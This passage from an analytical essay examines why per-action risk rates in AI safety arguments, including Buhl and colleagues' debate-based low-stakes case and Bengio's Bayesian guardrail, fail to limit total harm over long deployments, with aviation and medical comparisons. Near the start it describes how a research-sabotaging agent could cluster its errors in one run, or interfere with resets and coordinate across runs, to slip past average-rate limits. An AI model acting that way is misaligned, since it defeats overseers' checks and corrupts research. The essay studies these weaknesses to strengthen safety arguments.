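| exactly 10 in every run | none | 0 |
| at random, independently | less than one in 10^18 | practically 0 |
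| 50 in one run out of five, none in the others | 20% | 200 |

An agent that wanted to sabotage research would behave as in the last row. A limit on the average error rate over all runs permits this, and the number of sabotaged papers then grows with the number of runs. A limit on errors within each run rules it out, however many runs there are. Buhl and colleagues propose calculating the expected number of bad actions, which is ten in every row. They also propose using a probability distribution for the error rate, which could reveal the problem if it describes how the rate varies from run to run.

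The argument also works only if the runs are isolated from each other. If the agent could continue a plan from one run to the next, ten bad actions per run would add up to 50 after five runs. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this danger. The resets are meant to prevent it, but the agent might interfere with the resets, or separate runs might coordinate without communicating because they come from the same underlying system.

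As a further safeguard, the company debates each finished paper several times and uses it only if it passes every time. If each debate independently passed one false paper in ten, six debates would pass only one in a million. But if the judge has a blind spot, the same false paper could pass all six.

In a footnote, Buhl and colleagues give the permitted loss over a long deployment as a bound of order

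ρk√T + ρε′T,

where ε′ is the error rate that remains after debate training. The second term is missing from *low stakes alignment* because Christiano assumes a perfect training objective there. If ρ and k are both one and ε′ is one in a thousand, the two terms are equal after a million decisions, at 1,000 each. After a billion, the first is about 32,000 and the second is a million. Low stakes keep the cost of each error small, but the permitted total still grows in proportion to T.

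One reader of Christiano's essay thinks existing techniques have largely solved the low-stakes problem, though without anything close to a formal proof. But Buhl and colleagues don't think current techniques can support a strong version of their argument, and they expect the low-stakes claim to fail for the most dangerous superhuman systems. They think the argument could be useful for early systems in careful conditions, which might help with the research needed for later ones. For higher stakes, they suggest applying debate to many candidate actions before one takes effect. This would reduce the number of errors, but those that remained could still do harm.

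### Stopping after the first failure

An operator can limit repeatable catastrophes to one by withdrawing the system after the first, but only if it can stop every copy before another one fails. Withdrawal doesn't change the chance of a first catastrophe, so it doesn't help if that catastrophe is terminal.

The table shows how many more erasures to expect between the first one and the shutdown if each copy of the file assistant does one task a minute and each task has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an erasure.

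| Copies | Shutdown an hour later | A day later | Thirty days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00006 | 0.001 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 1.4 | 43 |
| 1 million | 60 | 1,440 | 43,200 |

The last column may be the realistic one, because people often don't notice that a file is missing until they need it. The delay starts when the harm occurs, not when someone first complains.

Withdrawing the assistant also limits its benefits. At this risk, it completes about a million tasks on average before its first erasure, however many copies share the work. ChatGPT received about 30,000 messages a second in July 2025. If each message had carried a one-in-a-million risk of failure, a promise to withdraw ChatGPT after the first failure would have ended the service after an average of 34 seconds.

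No company would keep a promise to withdraw its system permanently after a failure. It would probably fix the fault and restart, and each restart allows at least one more failure. The total number of failures is then capped only if the faults run out, and a developer can't assume they will, because fixes sometimes introduce new ones. Withdrawal works best early in a gradual roll-out, when one switch can still stop every copy.

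### A guardrail that checks every action

Another approach is to judge each action just before the system takes it. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio describes ordinary safety tests as spot checks that can reveal bad behaviour but can't rule it out. He proposes estimating the risk of each action and blocking any that look too dangerous.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) works out the mathematics of a guardrail that considers many theories of how the world works. Each theory has a weight, which rises when the theory predicts events well. The guardrail ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all those above it. It blocks a proposed action if any remaining theory gives that action a probability of harm above a threshold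 C.

If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's starting weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never underestimates an action's risk, however long the guardrail runs. The proof resembles one about fair gambling, where a player's chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20 is at most one in 20. The reciprocal of the true theory's weight, like the player's money, doesn't rise on average, so the chance that the weight ever falls to a twentieth of its starting value is also at most one in 20. If δ is one in 20, the guardrail still considers the true theory at any weight above that level.

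So δ covers the whole deployment at once, but C applies to each action separately. By the union bound,

P(any harm in T actions) ≤ δ + CT.

With δ at 1% and C at one in a million, the bound is 2% for 10,000 actions and above 100% for a million. If the harm can happen more than once, the expected number of harms over T actions can be as high as (δ + C)T, because in the unlucky cases the guardrail may underestimate the risk of every action.

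Bengio and colleagues mention accumulation only in a footnote and don't list it among their six open problems. They tested the guardrail in a game with ten actions and at most 25 steps, in which too high a reward causes an explosion and ends the game. Even a comparison guardrail that used the true risks let many games end in an explosion when C was 0.1. They explain in the footnote that a 0.1 risk on every step gives a 93% chance of an explosion over 25 steps. By the same formula, a C of 0.01 allows a 22% chance, and keeping the chance to 1% requires a C of about 0.0004.

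A developer could repair the argument by lowering C in proportion to 1/t² as the deployment goes on. The guarantee holds in every round, so C doesn't have to stay constant. But the guardrail, which is already overcautious, would then block more and more actions. The game has 1,024 possible reward rules, all equally likely at the start, so with δ at 5% the guarantee needs an α below about one in 20,000. In the experiments, an α close to zero made the guardrail reject almost everything. Bengio lists overcaution first among his open problems.

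The developer could instead define harm as any catastrophe in the rest of the deployment, since the mathematics allows "harm" to depend on a theory in any way. A single check at the start would then limit the total. But each theory would have to predict everything the system will do later, including how it will respond when the guardrail blocks it.

### Safe in the limit

Some guarantees are only that a system will eventually be safe. The forum post *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* starts from a proof that a certain agent becomes benign over time, with probability 1. Its author would prefer an agent that is safe for its whole life, but argues that this can't hold with probability 1 for an agent that learns what people value. Some sequence of observations would convince such an agent that everyone is better off dead. Cosmic rays can flip bits in a computer's memory and have a tiny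 chance of producing that sequence.

The author accepts this risk but asks whether there is a stronger goal than eventual safety. One reply suggests a PAC-type bound, under which the agent is probably close to optimal by time T. This is stronger because it sets a date, but it still permits any number of catastrophes before T. Another reply recommends delegative reinforcement learning, in which the agent defers to a human adviser unless it is confident that the adviser might act the same way. Its regret bound also covers the early rounds, and the agent becomes more cautious the further ahead it plans. As with a mentor, the guarantee depends on the adviser avoiding irreversible mistakes.

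Another reply is that an event can be possible but unlikely in the time available. Suppose a catastrophe requires a hundred particular bits to flip in the same round, each with an independent chance of one in ten billion. The chance per round is 10^−1000, and the chance over 10^20 rounds is at most 10^−980. The cosmic-ray argument rules out a safety probability of exactly 1, but the danger over this fixed horizon is negligible.

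Eventual safety is too weak a goal for ordinary risks, because an agent that causes a catastrophe in each of its first million rounds and none afterwards still counts as safe in the limit. A more useful goal is to keep the chance of any catastrophe over a stated horizon small, which even imperfect hardware can do.

### Deriving a rate from a total

Safety arguments in civil aviation go in the opposite direction, from an acceptable total to a rate. US safety guidance calls a failure condition "catastrophic" if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aeroplane, and such conditions must be "extremely improbable". An encyclopedia article on the guidance, *AC 25.1309-1*, explains this as so unlikely that nobody expects it during the entire operational life of all aeroplanes of one type, so the definition itself includes a time horizon and covers the whole fleet.

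Engineers then need a number they can check. The current guidance, the US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), includes an appendix on calculating average probability per flight hour. At the usual target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would be expected to have about 0.1 catastrophic failures from one failure condition over 30 years.

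The rate can substitute for the total only while the fleet stays near the assumed size. If the aircraft sells ten times as well as assumed, the expected count rises to one, and it is no longer reasonable to expect that the failure will never happen. The standard also applies to each failure condition separately, so an aircraft with a hundred such conditions, each exactly at the limit, would have ten expected failures across the original fleet.

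The FAA doesn't rely on probabilities alone. Its rule has a separate requirement about single failures that applies even to structural parts that have already passed tests for fatigue and damage. For some emergency evacuation equipment, the FAA considers the circumstances too varied to determine a probability, so it requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead.

A low rate can still produce a growing number of crashes if traffic grows. The White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security's *Final Report to President Clinton* (1997) put the fatal accident rate of US commercial aviation at 0.3 per million departures and said it had been flat for two decades. The commission warned that the number of accidents would rise with traffic unless the rate fell. It cited a Boeing projection that, if the global rate did not change, an airliner would crash somewhere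 in the world almost every week by 2015. GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, similarly calculated that fatal accidents in private and other non-airline flying would rise from an average of 380 a year to 484 by 2007.

The White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security recommended cutting the fatal accident rate by a factor of five within ten years. After such a cut, the yearly number of fatal accidents would return to its old level once traffic had grown fivefold, which takes about 33 years at 5% annual growth. Keeping the yearly number constant indefinitely would require the rate to fall as fast as traffic grows, and the total over all years would still rise.

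Ten years later, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2007) reported a 65% fall in fatal air crashes, short of the 80% needed for a fivefold cut. By then investigators had too few crashes to learn from, and analysts had turned to data from safe flights. The warning didn't come true, but it had assumed that the crash rate would stay the same, and the industry lowered it.

### When a rate is the right measure

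Both catastrophes and benefits add up over a long deployment. A vaccine that saves a thousand lives for each death it causes will cause more deaths as more people take it, and a limit on total deaths would stop the program when it was doing the most good. If each round brings a benefit b and has a probability ε of a catastrophe with harm V, the average gain per round is b − εV. When this is positive and society can bear each loss, a longer deployment is better, and knowing the rate is enough to show this.

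The same comparison works, on average, for terminal catastrophes. If the benefits stop when the catastrophe happens, the expected gain over T rounds is

(1 − (1 − ε)^T)(b/ε − V),

which is positive exactly when b is greater than εV, whatever the horizon. This is a real point in favour of rates, but the average can hide a bargain that many people would refuse. With b at 1, ε at one in a million and V at 900,000, the expected gain over a billion rounds is about 100,000, yet the deployment is almost certain to end in catastrophe. The people who bear the loss may also not be those who receive the benefits. And V has to include whatever a safer system could have provided later, which makes it much larger if a short delay would reduce ε.

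Human performance can also be measured as a rate. If the hospital dosing program causes 36.5 deaths in ten years while doctors would have caused 365 on the same prescriptions, refusing to use the program until it causes no deaths would lead to more than 300 additional deaths over that period. As with deaths per mile, the comparison is fair only if the program doesn't lead to many more prescriptions. It is also less fair if many of the program's failures can happen at once. Doctors' mistakes are mostly scattered across hospitals and years, whereas a shared fault in the program could give thousands of patients the wrong dose on the same morning, more than the hospitals could treat.

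A cap that holds for all time can also forbid useful action. The cumulative risk of any activity with a constant risk eventually exceeds any fixed cap, so such a cap would rule out driving, surgery and flying. People reasonably accept a rate of harm from these activities and try to lower it. A cap makes more sense for harms too severe to absorb even once, such as the release of a dangerous virus, and it needs to cover a period that people can plan for. A limit that resets every year doesn't cap the total, since a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe each year adds up to about 10% over a century.

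Doing nothing can also carry a risk that accumulates. In the forum debate, the defender of delegative reinforcement learning wants a version that tolerates a slightly unsafe adviser, because she expects that a well-behaved AI will have to block dangerous AIs, which its human adviser couldn't do alone. If an existing danger has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, a system that removes it but adds a 0.1% yearly risk cuts the chance of a catastrophe over 50 years from 39% to 5%. A flat ban on any new risk would reject that system. A safety argument should instead compare the total risk with and without the system over the same 50 years.
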